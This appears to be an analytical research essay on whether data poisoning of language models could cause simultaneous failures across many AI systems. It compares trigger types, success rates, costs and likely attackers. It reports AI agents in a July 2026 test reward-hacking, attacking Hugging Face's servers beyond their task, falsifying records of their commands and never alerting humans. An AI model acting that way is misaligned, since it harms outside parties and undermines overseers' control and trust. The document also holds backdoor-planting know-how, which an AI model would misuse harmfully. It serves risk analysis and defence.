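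Two developers can use the same archive and still keep different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran the quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM on the same Common Crawl snapshot and compared the 1,000 websites that each classifier favored most. Only 368 were on both lists. This would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who owned a few websites. It matters less for an attacker whose comments are spread over thousands of sites, because developers who keep different sites could still both collect some of the comments.

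But different pages may not work equally well. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a handful of poisoned examples. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they used. They found the strongest sets by searching for them. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, random sets of nine examples averaged 20% success, and the best of 120 such sets reached 58%. Two developers whose filters kept different poisoned pages might therefore end up with backdoors of very different strength. The variation should be smaller with several hundred pages than with nine, since strong and weak examples would average out.

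The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so we don't know how far any of this applies to those models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) notes that classifiers were used to pick out educational text for Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3, as they were for FineWeb-Edu, but that the two models' training sets are not public.

No published experiment appears to have put one set of poisoned pages through several developers' complete training pipelines. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) comes fairly close. It replicated two of the backdoors from the pretraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish and prompt-stealing, in a separate training run, but tested the model without any safety training. This helps show whether another team can repeat the method, which is easier than making the same pages work in every developer's pipeline. Draganov and colleagues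 make a broader claim about fine-tuning data, that their attack works whichever model a developer trains on the poisoned set.

Hu and colleagues give the best indication of how unevenly different models might respond to the same trigger. With the file-path trigger, their three 4-billion-parameter models produced the attacker's command in 37% to 62% of single attempts. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models did so in 1.5% to 26%, and the three smallest in less than 2%. If nine companies each ran one of these models, the trigger would often work at three of them and might rarely work at most of the others. Models from different developers would probably vary more, since these nine were trained on the same data with the same recipe.

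A backdoor might also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested this on several pairs of models, including a transfer from Llama 2 to Mistral, and reported that its specially designed triggers generally carried over. The effect was stronger when the triggers' parts appeared often in the training text. A rare string planted on web pages would probably not carry over, because the first model's ordinary outputs would seldom contain it.

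### One popular model might be enough

An attacker may need to poison only one developer's model to make many systems fail at once. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of companies' spending on language model APIs, with Anthropic alone receiving 40%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic. Market shares also change quickly. OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% in two years, by the same estimates. Public use is concentrated too. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

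An attacker is far more likely to poison at least one of several models than all of them. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a model with the backdoor. The chance that at least one does is about 41%, while the chance that all five do is 0.001%. Shared training data would correlate the outcomes, making it more likely that all five models have the backdoor and less likely that at least one does. But unless the correlation is almost perfect, an attacker who needs only one model has much better odds than one who needs all five.

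A provider's market share is larger than the share of systems that run any one of its models, because each provider sells several. But if a provider trained those models on much the same text, poisoned documents in that text could have put the same backdoor in more than one of them.

The backdoored model also has to be in service when the trigger arrives, and models don't stay in service long. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after its release. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after about 22 months. An attacker who posts poisoned text on the web today doesn't know when a developer will collect it, how long training will take or when customers will switch to a newer model. Companies also run models of different ages at the same time, and those trained before the attacker posted anything don't contain the backdoor.

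If the poisoned pages remain in the archive, the next model may learn from them too, so replacing old models with new ones protects less than it seems to. Several generations could then carry the same backdoor, which would help an attacker who can't predict release dates and make reverting to an earlier version a less reliable fix.

### Triggers that someone must deliver

A rare string never appears by chance, so the attacker has to put it where the agents will read it. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it was in a support ticket, a chat message, a log or a settings file. A single email might be enough to reach one agent, but to reach thousands of organizations on the same day, the attacker has to put the string in something that all their agents read, such as a popular web page or a software update.

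*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats broadcasting the trigger as a separate step from planting the backdoor, and someone else may carry it out. But blocking the broadcast does not protect every system, because agents that exchange messages can compromise one another. The paper illustrates this with invented numbers for two kinds of agent. Each row gives the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises before someone removes it.

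```
                         networked agents    isolated agents
one networked agent            0.75                0.40
one isolated agent             0.55                0.45
```

Neither kind of agent could sustain an outbreak alone, because each compromised agent compromises, on average, fewer than one other of its own kind. But the two kinds also infect each other. The growth factor per round is the largest eigenvalue of this table, 1.092, so the outbreak grows by about 9% each round. The paper's second set of numbers, which are for stricter isolation and faster removal, gives a factor of 0.381, so the outbreak dies out.

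An outbreak can expand without being synchronized. At 9% a round, the number of newly compromised agents takes about 78 rounds to grow a thousandfold. That is more than three days if agents exchange messages once an hour, which gives operators time to react, but less than an hour and a half if they exchange messages every minute. The same reasoning would apply to agents that already carry a backdoor and pass the trigger to one another. However, the payload would have to make each agent copy the trigger accurately, which a payload that produces gibberish is unlikely to do.

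### Triggers that turn up by themselves

If the trigger is an ordinary string that already appears in normal use, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it but can't control when it appears. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used contain one company's name, so they would appear mainly on that company's machines. A path found on every computer would set off the backdoor for one customer after another in the model's first days of use. The provider would then probably withdraw the model long before most organizations depended on it.

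*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the conversation rather than by any text from the attacker. The model attempted the malicious action 1% of the time in conversations shorter than 500 tokens and often, but not always, in longer ones. Users reach that length at different times, so the failures would be frequent but not synchronized.

A date trigger avoids both problems, because it reaches every system at about the same time and nobody has to send it. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the agents in *SilentCall* added a hidden command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker on at least 99.6% of requests, with one attempt at each. When it gave an earlier year, they did so on at most 0.6%.

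Those agents learned the trigger from thousands of examples chosen by the people who trained and published the model. No one seems to have published a test of a date trigger planted through web pages. A date might be easier to plant than other everyday strings, because a date several years ahead is uncommon in the training text but appears in many prompts once it arrives. *SilentCall* tested only the change of year, so it is also unclear whether a model could learn a particular day as its trigger.

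Models have no clock and get the date only from the surrounding software or a document, so a date trigger would not affect systems whose prompts omit the date. The date also changes at different times around the world, so operators in later time zones could have up to about a day's warning. Developers who suspect a date trigger can easily test for it by putting each of the next 1,095 dates into a set of test prompts, which covers three years. Rare-string triggers are harder to test for because there is no comparably short list of strings to try.

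News events could work in a similar way. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) fine-tuned models to misbehave when they saw headlines about events after their training cutoff. Models could often distinguish past events from future ones, and linear probes of their activations did so with 90% accuracy. But ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the largest model tested. *ContextBench* (2025) used the same kind of backdoor, with headlines from 2023 as the trigger, to test methods that search for triggers.

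A backdoor that responds to any recent headline would start firing soon after the model's release, whenever a user mentioned the news. To synchronize failures, the attacker would need the model to recognize one particular event, which the attacker would have to know about before training. News of even a major event would reach AI systems unevenly. An assistant that searches the web might read about it within minutes, while an agent that sorts invoices might never see it.

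A date therefore looks like the most suitable of these triggers for making many systems fail at the same time. It is also among the triggers with the least evidence that an outsider could plant them.

### One success in 32 is the wrong measure

Whether one trigger would make most systems fail together depends on its chance of success on each attempt. The best-known result from Hu and colleagues, 92.7%, is the share of prompts on which their largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, and it is easy to misread as the success rate for a single attempt. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and an intruder needs only one success.

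If every prompt had the same chance *p* on each attempt, we could work that chance out from the published figure:

```
P(at least one success in 32 attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^32

0.927 = 1 − (1 − p)^32,  so  p ≈ 0.08
```

On that assumption, the backdoor would fail about 92 times in 100. But prompts are not all alike, and if attempts are independent, the assumption gives the lowest average success rate consistent with the result. The highest is 92.7%, which would occur if 92.7% of prompts worked every time and the rest never did. We cannot tell from the 32-attempt figure alone where the average falls between 8% and 93%.

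The measured averages after all post-training are well above the equal-chance calculation.

| Trigger and model size | At least one success in 32 | Per attempt, if all prompts were alike | Per attempt, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

With the file-path trigger, about 7% of prompts never produced the command in 32 attempts. That would almost never happen if every attempt had a 50% chance of producing it, so some requests must set off the backdoor much more reliably than others. Organizations often give many agents the same instruction. A thousand agents given the same setup request would tend to either all fail or all escape. If the agents were doing varied work, it is more likely that only some would fail, perhaps half.

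The rare string is a much weaker trigger. If an attacker delivered it to a thousand agents and each handled one task, about 18 would produce the command. An agent that encountered the string in 32 different tasks, with a 1.8% chance each time, would have about a 44% chance of producing the command at least once. The table's figure is only 10.5% because it comes from repeating each task 32 times, and most tasks never set off this backdoor however often the agent tried them.

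Whether those extra successes matter depends on the payload. If the command disables the machine, failures accumulate while the trigger remains, and even a low success rate per attempt could disable most of the agents within a day. If the payload only spoils one answer, the agent usually succeeds when it tries again, and about 2% of the agents are failing at any moment. A payload that produces gibberish therefore needs a high success rate per attempt to do much harm, but the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted did have a high rate.

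### What the CrowdStrike outage shows about shared components

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no documented case of a dormant instruction being triggered and causing destructive action across many AI agents. The best comparison comes from conventional software.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already loaded it, and staff had to fix many by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 97% of its Windows installations were working again after six days and 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled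 about 7,000 flights over five days.

The cause resembled a backdoor with a trigger, although nobody planted it. CrowdStrike's analysis traced the crash to a defect that had been in the software since February. The program supplied 20 values to a component defined to use 21. Earlier configuration files had never used the last value, so neither testing nor months of normal operation exposed the fault. The July file used it, and computers around the world that were switched on to receive the file crashed.

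The outage suggests that one component is enough to make many systems fail at the same time. Fewer than one Windows machine in a hundred failed, yet the effects were severe because those machines belonged disproportionately to airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organizations. A poisoned AI model's market share may be a similarly poor guide to how much disruption the model could cause.

In other ways, CrowdStrike had advantages that an attacker posting web pages would lack. It could send updates directly to every customer's machine, and the faulty file crashed almost every computer that loaded it. An attacker would have no direct way to send a planted string to every system, and the only serious payload planted through pretraining so far works on about half of attempts at best. Using a date as the trigger would come closest to matching the speed of the update, if the systems' prompts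 contain the date.

Recovery could be faster or slower than it was after the CrowdStrike outage. Many companies reach their model over the internet, so a provider could switch all its customers to another model without sending anyone to a machine. Organizations that run their own copies would have to replace them separately. CrowdStrike's engineers also knew which file they had just sent out, whereas a date trigger would fire when nobody had changed anything, so the provider would first have to work out that the model was at fault. It would then have to find a replacement that had not been trained on the same poisoned pages.

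## Who would plant such triggers, and what would they gain?

The first condition in the chain is that someone tries to plant a trigger. Many people and some governments have reasons to damage AI systems or the organizations that use them, but they would choose poisoning only if they expected to gain more from it than from other uses of the same effort.

### Why poisoning looks like a poor investment

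An attacker weighing the decision would have to work out something like this:

```
expected net gain =
    P(attack works) × (value of the effect − damage to the attacker's own side)
  − cost of planting and waiting
  − P(identified) × cost of being identified
```

Skeptics argue that the result is usually low or negative. The attacker can do little about the first probability, and may not know whether a developer used the text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, illustrates this with propaganda. In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation operation. When the lab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of articles from this site, the model could not reproduce the rest, though it continued an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word.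 Meta may still have trained on the Doppelgänger pages, because models memorize only some of their training text, but the operators couldn't have been confident that their work had any effect.

Waiting also reduces the value of an attack. The training data for that Llama model ended in December 2023, and Meta released the model in July 2024, so even its newest training text was about seven months old by then. By the time a model comes out, the intended victim may have switched to another supplier.

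The attack may also harm the attacker's own side. Text in a shared archive can reach models that the attacker's government, company or customers use. And because the poisoned pages are public, a rival who recognizes them might learn the trigger and use it first.

Attackers also have faster tools than data poisoning. They can steal a password, compromise a software package, publish a false web page or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in something that a finished model reads. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on an online article that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly found the article through live web search, since no developer trains and releases a model in a day.

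The table uses invented figures to compare poisoning with compromising a software package. Under its assumptions, success is worth $100 million to the attacker and being identified costs the attacker $5 million.

| | Poisoned web text | Compromised package |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success × value | 0.1% × $100 million = $100,000 | 5% × $100 million = $5 million |
| Cost of the work | $20,000 | $1 million |
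| Chance of identification × its cost | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | 20% × $5 million = $1 million |
| Expected net gain | $30,000 | $3 million |

On these figures, an attacker would gain from poisoning on average, but would gain a hundred times more from the package. If a successful poisoning also did $50 million of damage to the attacker's own side, the attacker would instead lose $20,000 on average.

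### How the XZ Utils backdoor compares

The best-documented example of patient software sabotage is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools used on many Linux computers. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021 and kept contributing useful work. Other people, probably invented, pressed the project's overworked maintainer to share control, and he did. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let its creator run any command on affected machines.

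| | Poisoned web text | XZ Utils backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before planting | Almost none, since anyone can post | Nearly 28 months to gain enough trust |
| Delay after planting | Months, until a developer releases a model | Three days to reach Debian's unstable version |
| Control | The attacker can't correct text that a developer has already collected | The attacker released a corrected version two weeks after the first |
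| Reach | Perhaps every customer of a popular model, if the backdoor survives training | Mostly test versions of Linux systems before its discovery |

The software attacker's clearest advantage over a data poisoner was control. Soon after the first release, a testing tool reported errors caused by the backdoor, and Jia Tan fixed them and invented an innocent explanation. Meanwhile, another programmer proposed an unrelated clean-up that would apparently have defeated the attack. Jia Tan could respond by rushing the new version into Linux systems. Someone whose poisoned pages had caused a similar problem could only post different ones and wait for the next model.

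But the case also weakens the claim that attackers prefer quick tools. Whoever was behind Jia Tan waited longer than a poisoner would usually have to wait for a new model. They lost all that work when the engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after its release, apparently before anyone had used it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. But they may have stayed anonymous. The internet company Akamai wrote that states are usually behind such long operations, but that nobody had traced this one to a specific culprit.

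### Why someone might plant a backdoor anyway

The comparison with faster tools matters most to an attacker who can run only one project. An intelligence agency runs many operations at once, and planting text takes little time or skill away from the others. Since a mild payload may take only a few thousand web comments, the agency could plant them without knowing whether they will work. Later models may also be trained on the same pages, which would give the attack more chances to succeed.

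Once a developer releases the model, the attacker can also test whether the backdoor works by trying the trigger. This is easier than DFRLab's test, which looked for memorized text, because the attacker knows which behavior to look for. If the backdoor works on half of attempts, ten independent tries would all fail only about one time in 1,000. If it works on 1.8% of attempts, as the weaker trigger did in the largest agent that Hu and colleagues tested, the attacker would need about 165 varied tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

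This lets an attacker commit few resources at first, learn later whether the backdoor exists, and only then decide whether to use it. Testing can't repair a failed backdoor, though, and it may leave a record with the provider. It also shows only how the released model responds, and customers' systems may respond differently because customers may have fine-tuned the model or restricted what it can do.

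Some attackers may also care little about damage to themselves, or may want the backdoor to lie dormant. Whether that makes a synchronized failure more likely depends on their goals.

| Attacker | Usual aim | Would they want many systems to fail at once? |
|---|---|---|
| State | Advantage over a rival, especially in a crisis | Sometimes, as a deliberate goal |
| Criminal | Money | Rarely, because most fraud needs working systems |
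| Propagandist | Wide repetition of a claim | No, because nobody listens to a broken chatbot |
| Activist | Less use of AI, or an end to its development | Sometimes, though most seem to want gradual damage |
| Insider | Revenge, or whatever a recruiter wants | Possibly |

### States and a weapon for a crisis

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats data poisoning as a national-security threat. Armies and government agencies reuse, share and adapt models, so one compromised model or dataset can reach many of them. A trigger that occurs only in a crisis would fire when people relied on the systems most, and the failures might look like ordinary errors, which would make the victim hesitate to blame anyone. Hershkovitz adds that a government cannot deter an attack it doesn't know about, and describes poisoned models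 as "pre-positioned assets".

Commercial language models are becoming more attractive targets. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pentagon is adopting them through a platform called GenAI.mil.

But a state would have trouble choosing the trigger. Hershkovitz expects dormant attacks to wait for a situation, such as a radio interference pattern that appears only in wartime, and says they do not rely on dates. That trigger suits models trained on sensor data, which web pages would not normally reach. A date could synchronize failures in language models, but few governments know years ahead which day they will need those failures. A rare string would let the state choose the day later, but the state would have to deliver it during the crisis, when network operators are on alert. The experiments with news headlines give little reason to think that scattered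 web pages could teach a model to recognize the crisis itself.

A government can't threaten anyone with a hidden backdoor without prompting a search for it. Military planners also wouldn't want to depend on a command that works half the time at best. Poisoning therefore makes more sense as a supplement to other attacks than as the core of a plan.

Damage to its own side may deter a state less than skeptics expect. The state knows which pages it posted, so it can keep them out of its own models' training data, though it would have to tell more people about the operation. Some governments also seem willing to risk wide damage. Hershkovitz cites NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack linked to Russian military intelligence. But a state can't count on staying anonymous, since in 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over the worldwide deployment of destructive malware.

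The memorandum explains motives better than it documents actual attacks. It says investigators have traced several poisoning incidents to contractors and other groups aligned with states, but it does not identify the incidents.

### Criminals and insiders

Hershkovitz describes criminals as seeking "silent advantage" rather than disruption. They might, for example, want a bank's fraud detector to overlook certain transactions. That requires the detector to keep working and the bank to keep trusting it. A failure across many banks would draw investigators and end the scheme.

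A criminal could try to extort money from a provider by threatening to disable its model, but would probably have to demonstrate the trigger to be believed, and the provider could then block it. Someone who bet on a fall in share prices wouldn't have to reveal anything in advance. A date trigger would suit that plan, but it would have to work on the chosen day, and the trades would leave a trail.

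Competitors have a similar problem. A company might want a rival's model to fail for every customer at once, but it might also poison its own model if both companies train on the same web archive.

Insiders can change training data directly, so they avoid most of the uncertainty about access. Hershkovitz distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from recruited employees, who plant subtle flaws meant to last. Employees with a grievance might want a mass failure for its own sake, while recruited employees would follow the aims of whoever recruited them. Insiders also have the best chance of using a date trigger, since the date triggers that worked in *SilentCall* came from people who controlled the model's training. But an investigation would begin with a short list of suspects.

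Outsiders can get some of the same advantages by tampering with what developers download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. These downloads bypass the web crawl and the first round of filters. A poisoned download would probably reach fewer systems than a leading commercial model does, unless many developers used it.

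### What the Pravda network has achieved

Propagandists are the clearest example of people publishing text on a large scale to influence AI. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) treats this as confirmation of a deliberate strategy and quotes John Mark Dougan, a propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

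A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, four times each in both places. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. All the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories or NewsGuard's specific prompts. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to warn against it.

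Their figures are more transparent than NewsGuard's, but the study was small and lasted only one day. Its explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist could deliberately choose topics that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

The two studies also can't show whether Pravda's text affected the models' training, because both tested chatbots that can search the web. DFRLab investigated training as a route and found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether models had learned from them, because the network published most of its material after the Llama model's training cutoff.

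Pravda may nevertheless already have enough reach to plant a backdoor with a mild payload. If its pages passed quality filters at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comment sections, about 2,200 would remain, far more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Developers can easily block websites they know about, however, and Pravda has no obvious reason to plant a backdoor, because its sponsors want chatbots to keep answering questions and people to believe the answers.

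### Activists who want AI to fail

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website operators to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Red Hot Cyber reports that its organizers have no faith in regulation and consider sabotage the only way to stop AI development. The source who told The Register about the campaign claimed to work for a major US technology company.

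The experiments with 250 documents inspired the campaign. When Anthropic published the results, it acknowledged that they might encourage attacks, but judged that the benefit to defenders was greater. The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, wrote that the research showed a few malicious documents are enough to "degrade model quality". That is misleading, because the poisoned models worked normally unless the trigger appeared.

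The published descriptions of Poison Fountain mention no trigger. If it worked as described, models would fail more often in general use rather than all at once, and developers could notice before release and discard the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that specialized models in hospitals and banks often have narrower training data and fewer checks than the big commercial models. The activists might therefore harm those organizations more than the companies they oppose.

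Activists could still become more dangerous than the present campaign suggests. People who want the public to stop relying on AI would gain more from one dramatic day of failures than from a slow decline in quality, and many would accept losses on their own side. They can also recruit volunteers openly, although this lets developers obtain samples of the poison and build filters for it.

### What the lack of known cases can tell us

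No one appears to have publicly confirmed a case of a harmful trigger planted in a production model through web text. The closest is the unconfirmed claim about DeepSeek's R1 model.

Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases, but in none of them did an attacker plant a trigger. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages by talking to it after its launch. Researchers showed that Wikipedia and image collections could be poisoned, but did not carry out an attack. In a controlled experiment, another team corrupted a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. The fourth case, Pravda, has no trigger.

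The lack of a known case is more reassuring the more likely it is that the public would have heard about a successful attack. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a production model contains such a backdoor. If nine in ten such backdoors would have become public by now, that estimate should fall to about 1%. If only one in ten would have, it should fall only to about 9%.

A dormant backdoor is closer to the second situation because it does nothing visible until someone uses it. Even then, the operator might record the result as an ordinary fault, though activists and extortionists would be more likely to announce themselves. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has used a backdoor to disable a popular model for long, but poor evidence that nobody has planted one.

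Attackers have also had little time to use the 250-document result. It appeared in October 2025, and anyone who acted on it would have had to wait for models trained on text collected after that date.

A count of known cases can miss an attack that is already under way, as happened in open-source software. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes the XZ backdoor as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. If so, there were no known cases the day before its disclosure, although the backdoor had already been in circulation for a month.

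Researchers could get better evidence by searching web archives for pages that seem designed to teach a model a trigger. Unlike incident reports, the archives would also contain failed attempts.

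## Is poisoning a likelier cause of simultaneous failure than strategic defection or distribution shift?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of poisoned web text disabling a production AI model, so past cases can't show how likely poisoning is compared with the other two causes. Strategic defection, in which AI systems stop cooperating to pursue their own goals, has no confirmed case either. But in July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on another company, though nobody had asked them to. Distribution shift, a change to conditions that training did not cover, has been measured most systematically, though with exam questions rather than in emergencies.

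Strategic defection and distribution shift, as explanations for simultaneous failure, also each depend on a doubtful step. The most likely cause may not be the one that would do the most harm.

### How copies of one model could defect together

A single AI system that stopped cooperating would gain little, because its operator could replace it. Suppose a system would gain *G* from defecting if enough others joined, and would lose *L* if too few did, because people would shut it down or retrain it. If it puts the chance that enough others will join at *p*, defecting pays when

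```
p × G > (1 − p) × L,   which means   p > L / (G + L)
```

If failure would be nine times as bad for a system as success would be good, it should wait to defect until it is more than 90% sure that the others will too. Operators would see good behavior until then, and perhaps a mass failure soon afterwards. Strategic defection, if it happened at all, would therefore tend to be synchronized.

Copies of one model could reach that confidence without a planted trigger. They have the same parameters, so a copy that reaches a decision by reasoning has reason to expect other copies in the same position to decide the same way. But copies in different jobs see different evidence at different times, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies relying on shared reasoning alone might defect weeks apart.

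A public event could set the timing. If every copy concluded that the outbreak of a war was the best moment to defect, the news would work as a signal even though nobody had trained the copies to respond to it. The copies could also communicate directly and find out which others would join instead of guessing. The July incident is mainly evidence about direct communication.

### The attack on Hugging Face

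The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing it. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of them. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, but all installed software through the same internal service. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task created a folder on that service, visible to other agents, with a request for help in its name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

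By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had quickly worked out how to calculate the hidden strings. But they believed that the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject any string obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the strings.

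The agents' search for information about the scoring program led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 joined in all. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

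### What the agents' coordination shows

The agents often understood messages that seem too short to follow without more context. METR suggests they may have shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They divided up the work and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, others began signing messages cryptographically. The coordination was far from perfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

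Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. The formula for defection assumes that a system weighs only its own gains and losses. If copies will accept losses to help each other, they might need much less confidence before acting together.

Running the same model on the same kind of problem does not seem to have been enough to make the agents act together. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. If the tasks were evenly distributed, more than 4,000 agents had a task that no model had solved. Most of those agents apparently never used the board, while nearly all the board's long-standing users joined the attack. The comparison is rough, because the agents ran on several models and some had far more time than others. But it suggests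 that communication did more to synchronize them than shared reasoning did.

### Why this was not a plan to seize power

The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the scoring program. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write his company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent that had organized much of the earlier work also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the search there found nothing useful for its task. A group seeking power would presumably have valued the access even if it didn't help with the task.

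OpenAI calls this behavior reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. These agents pursued their assigned task so single-mindedly that they ignored its limits, whereas a strategic defector abandons its assigned task for a goal of its own.

OpenAI also reviewed records from the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to break into systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. Some of these break-in attempts earned rewards, which taught the model to repeat them. OpenAI found agents trying to trick automated graders, and saying so openly in their reasoning, but little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. METR reached a similar conclusion about July. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands, but the cases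 it found were small tests aimed at the scoring program.

Some of the evidence is less reassuring. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring infrastructure or credentials such as passwords, which would be useful for almost any goal. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none alerted one.

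METR also had no mandate to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, because they were too long for people to read. Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, which was sometimes another copy of Sol.

The case for strategic defection is therefore weakest in its assumption that the systems share a hidden goal. The July incident showed that copies can coordinate and will break rules together, but nothing published about it shows that they had a lasting goal of their own that they kept hidden from people. The agents also ran without the safeguards that customers' systems have. OpenAI says the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. However, OpenAI measured that reduction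 itself, and many more agents are in everyday use than in any test, so even a low rate could produce some attacks.

### How an unfamiliar situation could make systems fail together

Training shapes what a model does in situations that resemble its training data. In an unfamiliar situation, the model has to extrapolate from the patterns it has learned, and models that learned from similar text by similar methods may make the same mistakes.

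Suppose several supermarket chains order stock with AI agents built on different developers' models, and all the models have learned that a jump in sales means lasting demand. In an ordinary week, an excessive order in one town does little harm. But if a flood causes panic buying across the country, all the agents order too much from the same suppliers on the same day. As shelves empty, shoppers buy more, and the agents treat this as further demand. The agents fail together even though nobody poisoned their training data and none of them is strategically defecting.

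Most of the evidence that models share blind spots comes from public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
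|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on sharing a company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

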